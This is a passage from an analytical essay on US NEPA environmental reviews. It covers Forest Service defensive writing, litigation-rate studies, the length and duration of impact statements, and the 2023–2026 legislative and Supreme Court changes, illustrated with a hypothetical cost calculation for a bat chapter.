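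The difference between the two groups matters more than the ranking. Line officers said their superiors judged them on measurable results, such as timber volume harvested or miles of stream restored. One respondent called these "quantifiable widgets". Another, after thirty years in the agency, could remember only a handful of line officers who had used a review to improve a decision, and said most saw it as something to "get through".

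Stern and Predmore (2011), in *Decision making, procedural compliance, and outcomes definition*, surveyed team leaders and line officers about recently completed reviews and found a similar division. Team leaders tended to see the decision as part of the review, while line officers more often treated the two as separate. Stern and Predmore thought that separating them was riskier. If a line officer decides outside the review, the readers most likely to act on the document are opponents and judges, so a specialist who wants the analysis to have any effect has good reason to write for them.

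### Few lawsuits, unevenly spread

Amanda Miner, Robert Malmsheimer and Denise Keele tried to find every lawsuit over the Forest Service's management of its land from 1989 to 2008. Malmsheimer submitted their article to Congress with his testimony, *Litigation and Increased Planning's Impact on Our Nation's Overgrown, Fire-Prone National Forests* (2015). The article covers 1,125 completed cases, of which the agency won 53.8 per cent, lost 23.3 per cent and settled the rest. Opponents filed an average of 56 cases a year, and about seven in ten alleged a violation of NEPA.

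The agency won 61 per cent of the cases filed up to 2002 but only 40 per cent of those filed in the next six years, mainly because it settled more often. In 2007 it won 29 cases and lost 30. The interviews of 2006 to 2007 and the large survey of 2008 therefore took place when the agency was doing unusually badly in court, which may have made staff more fearful than they were before or afterwards.

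Fleischman and colleagues used the agency's own database to count both decisions and lawsuits. From 2005 to 2018 the Forest Service made 33,976 decisions. Categorical exclusions covered 82.3 per cent, environmental assessments covered 15.8 per cent, and only 1.9 per cent needed a full impact statement. The median review took 131 days, but the median impact statement took 882. An *Erratum* (2022) raised the count of projects challenged in court from 292 to 318, still less than one per cent of the decisions. The agency lost 19 per cent of the resolved cases, or about 36 in fourteen years. But 41 per cent of the cases had no recorded result, so the true number of losses may be higher.

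Opponents challenged about 2 per cent of the assessments in court, but 17 per cent of the impact statements. The second figure is close to the one-in-five risk that made the invented bat chapter worth writing, so a team working on a full statement has good reason to prepare for a lawsuit.

Lawsuits and impact statements also varied by region. The Pacific Northwest region had about 13 per cent of the agency's land but 22 per cent of the lawsuits that Miner and her colleagues counted. It also wrote more impact statements between 2005 and 2018 than any region except California's. The Southern region made more decisions than any other but wrote fewer than twenty impact statements, and the agency won its highest share of cases there. This pattern could arise because fear of lawsuits leads teams to write longer reviews, or because western forests have more projects that damage the environment and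 provoke opposition. Nobody has separated the two explanations.

These figures weaken the claim that NEPA paralysed the agency. According to *Environmental impact assessments not the main barrier*, which also uses Forest Service data, NEPA accounts for about a fifth of the time planned for carrying out a project. For most actions, awarding the first contracts and starting work took at least as long as the review.

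The number of new projects fell by more than half over the period, and scholars disagree about why. Fleischman's group suspected tight budgets and the rising cost of fighting fires. In *Response to the journal of forestry article*, Morgan, Niccolucci and Berg (2021) agreed that the number had fallen but found that the budgets supporting NEPA work had been flat or rising. Fear of lawsuits could have contributed, but the agency's database cannot show whether it did.

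### How rare lawsuits can affect ordinary documents

One explanation for defensive writing is that the few losses in court are disruptive and people remember them. There is good evidence of the disruption. In the Forest Service's Northern Region, opponents took more than 70 projects to court from 2008 to 2013. In some recent years, a spokeswoman said in *More on litigation and forest management in the Northern Region* (2014), lawsuits had held up 40 to 54 per cent of the timber the region planned to sell. A ruling can also affect much more than the project in dispute. One court decision stopped the whole agency from using a categorical exclusion for small timber projects.

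The best example of a court loss that staff remembered involves a paper on logging after wildfires. An environmental group commissioned it from eight scientists in 1995, and no journal published it. According to the USDA Forest Service, courts ruled against the agency in four cases because its files did not adequately show that staff had considered the paper. Other opponents then sent in their own reading lists, some with more than a hundred entries, and Bosworth's team thought managers might feel they had to discuss every item. A few rulings could therefore add pages to the reviews of many later projects. Some of those pages may have been worth writing, since an agency can learn from answering its scientific critics.

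Staff also cannot predict which projects opponents will challenge. Bosworth's team acknowledged that the great majority of timber sales went ahead without a challenge, but said that employees treated almost every project that disturbed the ground as a potential target. Staff on one Michigan forest assumed that every decision would draw an appeal. Opponents had to appeal within the agency before they could sue, so the number of lawsuits understates how often staff had to defend their work. No study has measured how likely employees thought a lawsuit was, a figure that would show whether they overestimated the risk.

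A second explanation, for which these studies offer no direct evidence, is that staff copy passages that have survived earlier challenges. This is plausible because reusing a paragraph that a judge has accepted takes little work and feels safe. But none of the studies compared the wording of one review with another, and the employees did not describe copying. The closest evidence comes from an Alaskan timber project, where staff reworked their documents to include the latest legal language after a court decision. This shows that they write in response to rulings, but not that they reuse old text.

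Another possibility is that nobody gains by being brief, but the surveys support this only in part. Line officers had a reason to want reviews finished quickly, and staff placed readability in the middle of their list. The large survey had no question about length, and the researchers did not find out whether anyone had been praised or promoted for a short document. Specialists may also have their own reasons to write at length. One told Stern's team that limiting specialists' analyses was "very dangerous to the integrity of the process". A hydrologist who thinks other people undervalue streams will want a full chapter on them even if nobody ever sues.

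The precautions may have kept the number of lawsuits low, so the low number does not show that they were unnecessary. But other evidence suggests that extra analysis is not the best protection. *Project risk and appeals in U.S. Forest Service planning* (Stern, Predmore and colleagues, 2013) examined 489 reviews to see what predicted appeals. Among the strongest predictors were staff turnover and poor relationships, both within the team and with outsiders. Team leaders usually have less control over turnover than over how much analysis to include.

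## 2013 to 2024: how long statements became, and how often they were challenged in court

The median impact statement the Forest Service finished between 2013 and 2018 was 365 pages long, compared with 447 pages for the whole government, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020). The council's staff identified 761 actions with a final statement from those years and a record of decision, and obtained both the draft and the final statement for 656 of them.

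| Pages | Shortest quarter, up to | Median | Mean | Longest quarter, from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, without appendices | 279 | 397 | 575 | 621 |
| Final, without appendices | 286 | 447 | 661 | 748 |
| Appendices to the final | not given | 423 | 1,042 | not given |

The mean is far above the median because a few statements are enormous. The First Responder Network Authority, which oversees a national communications network for emergency services, wrote four that averaged 5,654 pages. Excluding those four lowers the mean from 661 pages to about 630 for the remaining 652 statements, but hardly changes the median. The median therefore better describes an ordinary statement, while the mean is more useful for estimating the total number of pages the government produces.

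Only 7 per cent of the final statements had 150 pages or fewer, the normal length under CEQ's 1978 regulations, and 27 per cent were within the 300 pages allowed for unusually complex proposals. These shares understate agencies' compliance because CEQ counted covers, summaries, lists of preparers and often the public's comments, which the regulations exclude from the page count. When CEQ counted only the main text of statements from 2018, 19 per cent were within 150 pages and 51 per cent within 300. The main text averaged 489 pages.

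### Where the pages came from

The average statement grew by 86 pages, or 15 per cent, between draft and final. CEQ attributed most such growth to comments and the agencies' replies. Half of the statements gained 33 pages or fewer, while 18 gained more than 1,000. Many agencies put the comments in an appendix, so the main volume contains only part of the increase. With appendices included, the average document grew by 47 per cent, from 1,159 pages to 1,703.

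However, comments on the draft cannot explain most of the main volume's length, because the average draft was already 575 pages long. Some of those pages may answer concerns raised during scoping. Others meet the requirements of other laws, and some agencies combine the statement with another document, such as a land management plan.

State highway departments drafted 423 impact statements in the summer of 1971. Most had fewer than 15 pages and only six had more than 85, according to Bennon and Wilson (2023) in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*. The 52 final statements that the Federal Highway Administration completed between 2013 and 2018 had a median of 437 pages.

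The typical impact statement has grown longer partly because the kinds of projects that get one have changed, and short statements have disappeared. Agencies completed 1,776 statements in 1976, 577 in 1984 and fewer than 200 a year by the mid-2010s. A small road improvement that received a ten-page statement in 1971 would now probably go through on a categorical exclusion or an environmental assessment. Nobody has worked out how much of the growth this explains, which would require comparing early and recent statements for similar projects.

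### How long the reviews took

People who argue about NEPA often cite two figures for how long statements take. Statements completed from 2010 to 2018 took 4.5 years on average, while those issued in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years. The figures measure different things, so they don't show that agencies halved the time. The first is a mean, which a few very slow reviews raise, and it covers the time from the notice of intent to the record of decision. The second is a median and stops at the final statement, which usually comes some months before the record of decision.

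The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) also contains figures that can be compared:

| From notice of intent to record of decision | 2010 to 2018 | 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Mean | 4.5 years | 3.8 years |

The median review time fell by about a year, and the average by about eight months. The share of final statements that agencies finished within two years of the notice rose from 24 per cent in 2019 to 41 per cent in 2024.

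CEQ published these results a week before President Biden left office and presented them as an achievement, so it had an interest in the comparison looking favorable. It did explain its change of method and had a good reason for the new end point, because an agency that has finished its analysis may delay signing a decision for reasons unrelated to the environment.

Measuring time from these dates has other weaknesses. It includes periods when nobody was working on the statement, for instance because the applicant had run out of money or changed the project. It leaves out work before the notice, so an agency can shorten the measured time by doing more of its studies first and announcing the review later. The data also omit unfinished statements, such as one that an agency began in 2021 and will finish in 2031. CEQ recommended following reviews from the year they started, including unfinished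 ones, as medical researchers do when some of their patients are still alive at the end of a study.

### One in 450, or more than one in four

Estimates of how often opponents go to court differ even more than estimates of duration. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) found that opponents challenged about 1 in 450 NEPA decisions. Bennon and Wilson found lawsuits against 28 per cent of the projects they studied. Both pairs counted carefully, but they used very different denominators.

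Ruple and Race took their lawsuit counts from the Council on Environmental Quality's annual *NEPA Litigation Surveys*, in which agencies reported 1,499 lawsuits from 2001 to 2013, or about 115 a year. Nobody knows how many NEPA decisions agencies made, because most agencies do not count their categorical exclusions and environmental assessments. The Government Accountability Office had estimated that impact statements were less than 1 per cent of all reviews. Ruple and Race assumed they were exactly 1 per cent, which gave about 51,000 decisions a year.

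In *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation*, Adelman and Glicksman read the same estimate differently, putting the annual number of reviews at about 145,000 for 2008 to 2015, of which about 0.3 per cent were impact statements. With 115 lawsuits a year, the rate would be about 1 in 1,260. The "1 in 450" figure is therefore rough, as Ruple and Race acknowledged, and the true rate could well be lower.

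Bennon and Wilson objected to counting exclusions because including tens of thousands of them makes even a large number of lawsuits look small. They took 355 large energy and transport projects whose final impact statements came out between 2010 and 2018, and searched legal databases for each project by name. They found lawsuits against 100 projects, including NEPA claims against 89. Counting only those 89 would have given a rate of 25 per cent.

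Once researchers divide by impact statements, most of the disagreement disappears:

| Study | What it counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | NEPA lawsuits | All NEPA decisions (estimated) | 0.22% |
| Ruple and Race | Court rulings on whether a final statement was adequate | Final statements | 16% |
| Adelman and Glicksman | Challenges | Actions needing a statement | 20% |
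| Bennon and Wilson | Projects with any lawsuit before construction | Large energy and transport projects with a statement | 28% |

Ruple and Race's two rates come from the same article. The 16 per cent figure leaves out lawsuits that the parties settled or dropped before a ruling, so opponents probably challenged a larger share of statements, closer to the other two rates. The Forest Service's own figure of 17 per cent also fits.

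The right denominator depends on the question. If a senator asks whether lawsuits overwhelm the government, the rate for all decisions shows that they do not. The consultants writing the bypass statement need the rate for full statements. Among Bennon and Wilson's projects, opponents sued over 26 per cent of the new highways and 20 per cent of the highway improvements, close to the one in five assumed for the bypass.

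The rates for single types of project are less reliable. Bennon and Wilson's most quoted result is that opponents sued over 64 per cent of solar projects, but there were only 22 of those, and seven fewer lawsuits would have lowered the rate to about a third. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025), a study of large wind and solar projects for the research institution Resources for the Future, found lawsuits against nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that completed an impact statement, according to the summary in REGlobal's *Barriers to building energy infrastructure in US*. Bennon and Wilson had found 38 per cent for wind, from 13 projects. Both studies show that projects meant to reduce pollution also face environmental lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson's explanation is that people sue over effects near where they live, and a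 solar farm can destroy desert habitat just as a mine can.

### What a sample of appeals leaves out

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, worked with a law firm to collect 387 cases that reached the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. The resulting study, *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, is best known for finding that litigation delayed the challenged projects by 4.2 years on average, a figure that *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) repeats.

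Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, called the restriction to appeals the study's "fatal weakness". The criticism is fair where delay is concerned, because a lawsuit settled after eight months never reaches an appeals court, so the sample contains mainly disputes that somebody was willing to litigate a second time. In Adelman and Glicksman's data from George W. Bush's presidency, the median NEPA lawsuit took 23 months. The delay to a project can be longer or shorter than the time in court, but the figure suggests that 4.2 years is not typical.

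Even the number of appeals is uncertain. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 234 appeals court opinions on NEPA for the same ten years. The Breakthrough Institute may have counted cases that the association left out or combined. The Institute's sequel, *The Procedural Hangover*, adds the lower courts and analyses more than 1,400 cases, which deals with the main objection.

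### Who gets sued, and who loses

Opponents challenge some agencies' statements in court more often than others'. Adelman and Glicksman compared each agency's share of the impact statements with its share of the lawsuits over them. The National Marine Fisheries Service, which protects ocean fish and marine mammals, wrote 1.4 per cent of the statements but faced 7.4 per cent of the lawsuits. The Federal Highway Administration wrote 8.2 per cent of the statements and faced only 2.2 per cent of the lawsuits.

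The highway figure is hard to reconcile with Bennon and Wilson's. If opponents challenge 20 per cent of all statements, and highways attract about a quarter of their proportional share of lawsuits, opponents should challenge about 5 per cent of highway statements. Bennon and Wilson found at least 20 per cent. They included lawsuits under any environmental law and searched for settled cases that never produced an opinion, which may account for part of the difference. The two figures also cover different years and projects.

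Agencies are sued much more often than they lose. Ruple and Race found that courts ruled 6.9 per cent of final statements inadequate from 2005 to 2013. That is still high enough to influence a careful manager, because it is 17 times the 0.4 per cent risk at which the bat chapter broke even. The rate was this high even though agencies had already covered most of the topics they thought a judge might ask about. But not every loss comes from an omission, and the cost of losing varies.

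A writer also cannot tell which omissions are most likely to lose in court. The most common complaints were that an agency had considered too few alternatives, had overlooked how a project's effects would add to those of other projects, had planned inadequate measures to reduce harm, or had made the study too narrow. Adelman and Glicksman found that none of these had a noticeably better chance in court than the others. The outcome depended more on things the writer could not control. In the lower courts, opponents were 2.8 times as likely to win under President Bush as under President Obama, and almost twice as likely to win before a judge appointed by a Democratic president. A team that starts a statement under one president may have to defend it under the next, before a judge it cannot choose, so it has a reason to cover everything.

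Environmental groups won 35 per cent of their cases in the lower courts, while other challengers won 16 per cent. Adelman and Glicksman took this as evidence that the groups sue over real defects and not simply to cause delay. The difference does suggest that the groups choose their cases well. But as Adelman and Glicksman conceded in a footnote, someone who wants to stop a road for any reason will also look for a real defect to sue over.

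### Do lawsuits make statements longer?

CEQ listed possible legal challenges among the reasons a statement might be long, but it did not try to measure their effect. The simplest test is whether the agencies that face the most lawsuits write the longest statements. The table combines CEQ's page counts with the lawsuit figures for six agencies that the sources define in the same way. A lawsuit ratio of 1.0 means an agency's share of the lawsuits matches its share of the statements.

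| Agency | Lawsuit ratio | Median time to decision | Median pages, final statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 1.8 | 4.2 years | 364 |
| Forest Service | 1.4 | 2.9 years | 365 |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 1.1 | 2.3 years | 479 |
| Bureau of Land Management | 1.0 | 3.8 years | 840 |
| Army Corps of Engineers | 0.5 | 5.2 years | 544 |
| Federal Highway Administration | 0.3 | 6.9 years | 437 |

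The two agencies sued most wrote the shortest statements, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of lawsuits simply made statements longer. The other four agencies show no clear pattern. The figures cover slightly different years, and six agencies are too few to establish a general rule, but they offer little evidence that more lawsuits go with longer statements.

Ruple and Race made a similar comparison using preparation time, for these six agencies plus the Department of Energy and the rest of the Department of Defense. They concluded that agencies that took longer tended to face fewer lawsuits. The Fish and Wildlife Service is an exception, since it was slower than most and had the highest ratio. The relationship was also not statistically significant. If preparation time had nothing to do with lawsuits, chance would still produce a pattern this strong about one time in five. The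 low ratio for highways contributes a good deal to the pattern, and Bennon and Wilson's results suggest that this ratio may be too low.

If the relationship is real, it could mean that thorough work prevents lawsuits. An agency that spends another year reviewing the bypass can count the trout, move the bridge and satisfy the anglers. Ruple and Race leaned towards this view and warned against strict deadlines, because a rushed review could lead to a lawsuit that takes longer than the time the agency saved.

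But the agencies also do different work. The Forest Service sells timber from public land in western states with well-organised environmental groups. The Federal Highway Administration mostly pays for roads that a state government wants and that many local people will use. Opponents might sue over logging more often than over roads even if both agencies spent the same time on their reviews. Comparing whole agencies cannot separate this explanation from the first.

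Bennon and Wilson thought that a project's source of funding helped explain how long its review took. Reviews averaged 2.4 years for solar projects and 9.6 years for new highways. Private investors usually pay for a solar farm, and each year of waiting puts their money at risk, so they may prefer to finish the review and accept a lawsuit. A public highway department has less to lose from waiting, so it can keep revising its study each time someone objects, to make it litigation-proof. On this view, fear of lawsuits lengthens reviews most for the types of project where lawsuits are rare, and they are rare because the extra work has prevented them.

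This is plausible, and it fits what Forest Service employees said about their own work. But it makes the fear theory very hard to disprove, because critics can call frequent lawsuits a burden and take rare ones as a sign that agencies must have spent years protecting themselves. Long highway reviews have other possible causes, such as changes of route and gaps in funding. Drafts showing which chapters the lawyers had asked for, or other evidence from inside the agencies, would help to decide between these explanations.

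An agency writes a supplementary statement when it has to add to or correct its analysis. Bennon and Wilson found that projects with a supplement were more likely to face a lawsuit, even after allowing for the type of project. They suspected that agencies write supplements when they expect to be sued. The correlation is only weak evidence of this, because agencies may also need supplements for projects that are unusually harmful or keep changing, and those projects would attract lawsuits anyway.

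Changes over time do not show whether lawsuits are the main cause of long reviews either. The number of new NEPA lawsuits fell by 30 per cent between 2001 and 2013, almost twice as fast as the number of final statements. Yet the average preparation time grew by 34 days a year between 2000 and 2012, according to NAEP figures cited by Adelman and Glicksman, when it should have fallen if lawsuits were the main cause. The extra time may have reduced the number of lawsuits, or something other than lawsuits may have slowed the work. CEQ's surveys of litigation stop in 2013, so they cannot show whether lawsuits increased when reviews became faster after 2019.

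Adelman and Glicksman also tested whether agencies learn from being sued. They expected agencies that were sued often to follow the rules more carefully and so lose less often, but opponents won about as often against these agencies as against those they rarely sued. This is evidence against the idea that years of litigation teach an agency to write documents that judges will accept, but it doesn't refute it, because opponents choose which statements to challenge. If the Forest Service's statements improved, environmental groups could stop suing over the sound ones and keep winning at the same rate against the rest.

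Fear of lawsuits is therefore still a reasonable explanation for some of the length, though the evidence for it is mainly what staff have said and the incentives they face. The government-wide numbers are not enough to confirm it or to estimate how many pages it adds.

### Pages and reused text

These studies of length and litigation did not compare the wording of different statements, so they cannot show how much of the text is boilerplate.

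Researchers could make such a comparison with NEPATEC, a large, searchable collection of NEPA reviews that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has assembled from many agencies. Software could look for near-copies of each paragraph, and researchers would then have to separate harmless repetition, such as summaries of the Clean Water Act, from copied forecasts.

The four statements from the First Responder Network Authority would be an obvious place to start looking for repetition, because one body wrote them all and they average more than 5,000 pages each. Their length doesn't prove that there is any, though.

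A search for copied wording would miss one common kind of reuse, because agencies may refer readers to an earlier analysis instead of repeating it. CEQ gave the lack of an earlier analysis as one reason that some statements are long. If the highway department cites sixty pages on trout from its last statement instead of copying them, the new statement grows by a sentence rather than sixty pages, but either way the department has done no new work on the trout in this river.

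## 2023 to December 2026: Congress and the Supreme Court limit length and lawsuits

Between June 2023 and December 2026, Congress wrote page limits into NEPA, CEQ withdrew its regulations, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies, and Congress then stopped courts from cancelling a project because its review was poor. These changes all affected the calculation that led an agency to pay for a chapter on bats. The expected harm to the agency from leaving the chapter out depended on how likely a lawsuit was, how likely the agency was to lose because of the omission, and how serious the consequences of losing would be. By the end of 2026, the consequences of losing had shrunk the most.

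### Page limits and deadlines

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, whose main purpose was to suspend the limit on federal borrowing, restricts environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for a proposal of "extraordinary complexity", and environmental assessments to 75. In 1978, CEQ had recommended that impact statements "normally" stay within the same limits. The new limits exclude citations and appendices, so an agency can comply by moving material to an appendix, and the Act sets no penalty for exceeding them.

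Moving pages to the appendices can still help. An official may actually read 150 pages on the river, the wetland and the wells, and specialists will know where to find the bat survey. But a judge can look at the appendices too, so an agency that feared a lawsuit had the same reason as before to write those pages.

The Act also gives agencies two years to finish a statement and one year for an assessment. An agency that needs longer can extend the deadline after consulting the applicant. If the agency is late, the applicant can ask a court to set a schedule. This added developers' lawsuits over delay to those opponents could already bring over what a review left out.

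Another provision requires agencies to let a project's sponsor prepare the review under their supervision. The agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it, but the sponsor writing the first draft has the most to lose from unfavorable findings.

The provision on research affects discovery most directly. When an agency decides which level of review a project needs, it does not have to undertake new scientific or technical research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and would not take unreasonable time or money. This principle is hard to fault, since it lets the agency skip counting bats that no route would disturb, but not test drilling that would show whether the northern route threatens the town's wells. The drilling won't look essential, however, until somebody suspects a problem with the groundwater. An agency that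 would rather not know can honestly say it has no reason to think the research would affect its choice.

### CEQ withdraws its regulations

In November 2024, a D.C. Circuit panel wrote that CEQ had never had the power to bind other agencies. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Jimmy Carter's 1977 order telling CEQ to write regulations. In February, a federal judge in North Dakota cancelled the latest revision of those regulations on the same ground as the D.C. Circuit panel. CEQ's withdrawal of the regulations took effect on 11 April.

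NEPA still requires impact statements, but much of the procedure came from the regulations. Only the regulations required all federal agencies to allow a 45-day comment period on drafts, prepare a record of decision, and name the environmentally preferable alternative.

At the end of June 2025 the main departments issued their own procedures, many of them as guidance, which they can change more easily than regulations. Several departments, including Interior, no longer require a draft statement to be published for comment. The statute requires an agency to invite comments when it announces that it will prepare a statement, before it has analysed anything.

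The Interior and Energy departments also handle the page limits in an unusual way. An official certifies that the statement covers the most important considerations within the limit, and that the agency judged anything treated briefly or left out to be comparatively unimportant. For fifty years, agency lawyers had advised including marginal topics. The certificate gives the agency something to show a judge when it has left one out, and the official who signs it at least has to think about which topics matter. But it could become boilerplate within a year, since the same wording fits every project.

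Some reviews became much faster. In May 2025 Interior finished an environmental assessment of the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah in 11 days, under emergency procedures for energy projects. In that time staff can assemble existing studies, which may be good for a site that companies have mined before, but they cannot observe a stream through a dry season. A tax and spending law of July 2025 offered a less drastic shortcut. If a developer pays 125 per cent of the expected cost of the review, the agency must finish an impact statement within a year or an assessment within six months.

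### A railway in Utah

The Uinta Basin in north-eastern Utah produces a waxy crude oil that companies mostly transport by lorry. Seven Utah counties formed a coalition to build an 88-mile railway connecting the basin to the national network, so that trains could carry the oil to refineries, many of them on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, approved the line in 2021 after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices.

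Eagle County in Colorado, through which many of the oil trains would pass, and several environmental groups sued. They argued that the Board should have looked harder at the extra drilling the railway would cause in the basin and the extra refining it would cause near people's homes in Louisiana and Texas. The Board had mentioned both but had not analysed them fully. The D.C. Circuit agreed with the challengers in 2023 and cancelled the approval.

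The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 29 May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Eight justices took part, and none dissented. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that the Board did not have to study the effects of oil wells and refineries that it did not regulate and that were separate from the railway in time or place. He wrote that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on a statement's scope and detail, so long as their choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He added that even if a statement is defective, a court need not overturn the project's approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project after a fuller analysis.

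Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result more simply, reasoning that the Board has no authority to reject a railway because of what customers do with the freight, so an analysis of refineries would not have helped it decide. Sotomayor thought the majority had unnecessarily rested its opinion on policy.

The policy argument was the theory of defensive analysis. Kavanaugh wrote that intrusive court rulings had caused "litigation-averse agencies to take ever more time and to prepare ever longer EISs". Forest Service staff had described much the same effect. But the majority stated this as history without testing it, and the government-wide figures on lawsuits and length do not confirm it. The railway case supports part of the theory fairly well. The Board had written 3,600 pages and still lost its approval in the lower court over topics it had treated too lightly, the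 kind of loss that persuades other agencies to write even more.

The Congressional Research Service titled its note on the ruling "Deference Squared" (listed in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026*, 2026). If lower courts follow the ruling, an agency is less likely to lose because it left out a marginal topic. Suppose the chance of losing over a missing bat chapter falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected loss then drops from 100,000 dollars to 20,000, and a chapter costing 40,000 is no longer worth including. So the Court may have removed the incentive for the marginal chapter more than a year before Congress did. That depends on agency lawyers believing that judges will follow the ruling, and lawyers who remember earlier promises of restraint may want to see some cases first.

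### The House bill

The SPEED Act, which the House of Representatives passed in December 2025, would have limited what courts could do when they found a NEPA violation. *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, published by IFP, a research group that wants faster construction, explains that a court could only have sent the analysis back to the agency, which would have had 180 days to correct it. The project would have continued in the meantime. Tim Walberg of Michigan, whose district includes half of John Dingell's former district, supported the bill. According to the Congressional Record, he told the House that it would make permitting "faster, more predictable, and more accountable".

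IFP praised the bill's simplicity but also reported the main objection to it. Participants at a Bipartisan Policy Center meeting had argued that courts would have no real power over an agency if they could not cancel an approval or halt work. The Senate never passed the SPEED Act, but its central idea became law by another route.

### The Act of December 2026

On 30 September 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which combined new rules for electricity transmission with changes to NEPA and several other environmental laws. The bill reached the Senate floor without a hearing or a committee report, which the law professor Vladeck (2026) complained about in *Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*. The Senate amended the bill and passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November, and the House passed the Senate's text unchanged, 249 to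 176, on 1 December. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* called it the biggest overhaul of permitting in decades and described a split between unions and the clean energy industry on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other.

**The deadline for lawsuits** has attracted the most attention, but it probably matters less than it sounds. Opponents used to have up to six years to sue and now have 150 days, a cut that Joule Post called the sharpest single change in the law. In an October memo that attacked the bill in general, Bookbinder conceded that people who have followed a review need far less than 150 days to decide whether to sue, and that they file as early as they can anyway. Since 2005, opponents of a highway have had at most 180 days to sue after an agency publishes notice of its approval, and since 2012 only 150. They still sued over about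 a quarter of the new highways that Bennon and Wilson studied. The new limit mainly protects lenders from unexpected late lawsuits.

Challengers can now sue only if they raised the issue during the public comment period and allege direct harm, according to Joule Post. The rule covers only projects whose comment period falls after the signing. It builds on the idea in *Vermont Yankee* that opponents should raise objections while the agency can still act on them. The rule is fair to an agency that nobody warned about a risk to well water, but harder on a family who learn of that risk only after the approval.

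The rule also fits poorly with the 2025 procedures. If an agency invites comments only when it announces the study, opponents can name topics that concern them but cannot point out errors in unwritten chapters. Courts will have to decide what counts as "raising the issue" under these procedures. Meanwhile, careful opponents will send letters listing every conceivable topic to preserve the option of suing over any of them, which may shift some of the encyclopaedic writing from agencies to their critics.

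The change in remedy alters an agency's incentives most. A court that finds a review inadequate may only return it for correction, and the approval "shall remain in effect" while the agency corrects the review, according to the amended text quoted in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026). A court also can no longer order work to stop before the trial is over solely because of a possible NEPA violation.

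If a judge finds that the bypass statement neglected the southern route, the department must now write the missing comparison while its contractors fill the wetland on the northern route. The forty acres may be gone by the time the department finishes, however good the comparison is.

Other provisions reduce what agencies have to study. According to the summary by the Senate ENR and EPW Democrats, NEPA does not apply to road projects that receive less than $10 million in federal funding. Under a clause that Bookbinder quoted, agencies do not have to consider scientific or technical research that becomes public after they announce a review.

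That clause addresses a real problem, since a cut-off date would have made it easier for the Forest Service to handle the long reading lists its opponents sent in. But the clause sets the cut-off at the beginning of the review. It could therefore free an agency from having to consider the anglers' fish counts, if they first publish them in response to the announcement, or anything a university discovers about the river during the two-year review. An agency may still read such work, and one that wants to make a good decision will, so the clause helps only an agency that would prefer not to. A cut-off at the end of the comment period would have dealt with the late reading lists just as well.

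### Can an agency still act on what it learns?

Sending an analysis back is useful only if the agency can then change the project. Another part of the Act limits such changes when the project's sponsor is outside the federal government, such as a state highway department or a power company. Federal agencies may not revoke, reopen or materially alter a permit they have granted for these projects, except in certain circumstances.

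Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law organisation that opposed the bill, analysed the Senate's amendment shortly before the first vote. It argued that the exception for "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate harm or damage" would not cover a project that slowly raises people's risk of cancer. The exception would presumably also not cover a build-up of selenium in fish over twenty years, like the one at the Ekati mine.

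Lawyers at Arnold & Porter read the restriction more narrowly. C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supported the bill for its effect on clean energy, commissioned their memo and sent it to Congress to answer legal objections from seventeen state attorneys general. The lawyers note that the Act also exempts court orders and anything an agency does "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", so on their reading an agency that found a serious problem while correcting its review might still be able to act on it. Earthjustice thought the same exemption too vague to rely on, and without hearings or committee reports, judges will have little besides the text to help them interpret it.

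The answer will determine how useful a corrected analysis is. Research could influence the operation of Glen Canyon Dam because its managers reset the water releases every year. If an approval is permanent in practice, a correction that arrives after it can inform only the next project.

### The bat chapter again

In the earlier invented example, a loss in court cost the agency 10 million dollars, mostly through delay. Suppose that the delay has gone and a loss now means 200,000 dollars of extra analysis. If the other numbers stay the same, the expected loss from leaving out the bats is

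0.20 × 0.05 × 200,000 = 2,000 dollars.

The chapter costs 40,000, so a manager who is careful with public money now drops it. With a one-in-five chance of a lawsuit, writing the chapter would at best break even, and only if omitting it were certain to lose the case.

Under the old calculation, an agency could also expect to save money by covering all thirty of its marginal topics. That is no longer true, because the expected loss from omitting all thirty is now about 31,000 dollars, less than the cost of one chapter.

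This is a very effective way to reduce padding, but the manager's calculation ignores whether a topic matters. If the groundwater study costs 400,000 dollars and omitting it is no more likely to lose a case than omitting the bats, the same manager drops the study too. Agencies sometimes used to drill wells for such studies because they feared losing in court, but the threat of a NEPA lawsuit now gives them almost no reason to.

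The 200,000 dollars may be too low. At the same odds, the bat chapter would again pay for itself if a loss cost 4 million, and a loss could cost that much. Banks may hesitate to lend while a case is pending. More important, large projects need permits under other laws, and a court may still be able to cancel those. The Arnold & Porter memo concluded that the Act leaves the remedies under those laws largely unchanged, with some exceptions.

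One of the exceptions affects the bypass, which needs a Clean Water Act permit to fill the wetland. According to Bookbinder, a court may now order the Army Corps of Engineers to correct a defective permit only if the defect presents an "imminent and substantial danger to human health or the environment". Harm to the trout would probably not meet that standard. Opponents might have a stronger case if the bypass threatened endangered species, though the Act also weakens the law that protects them.

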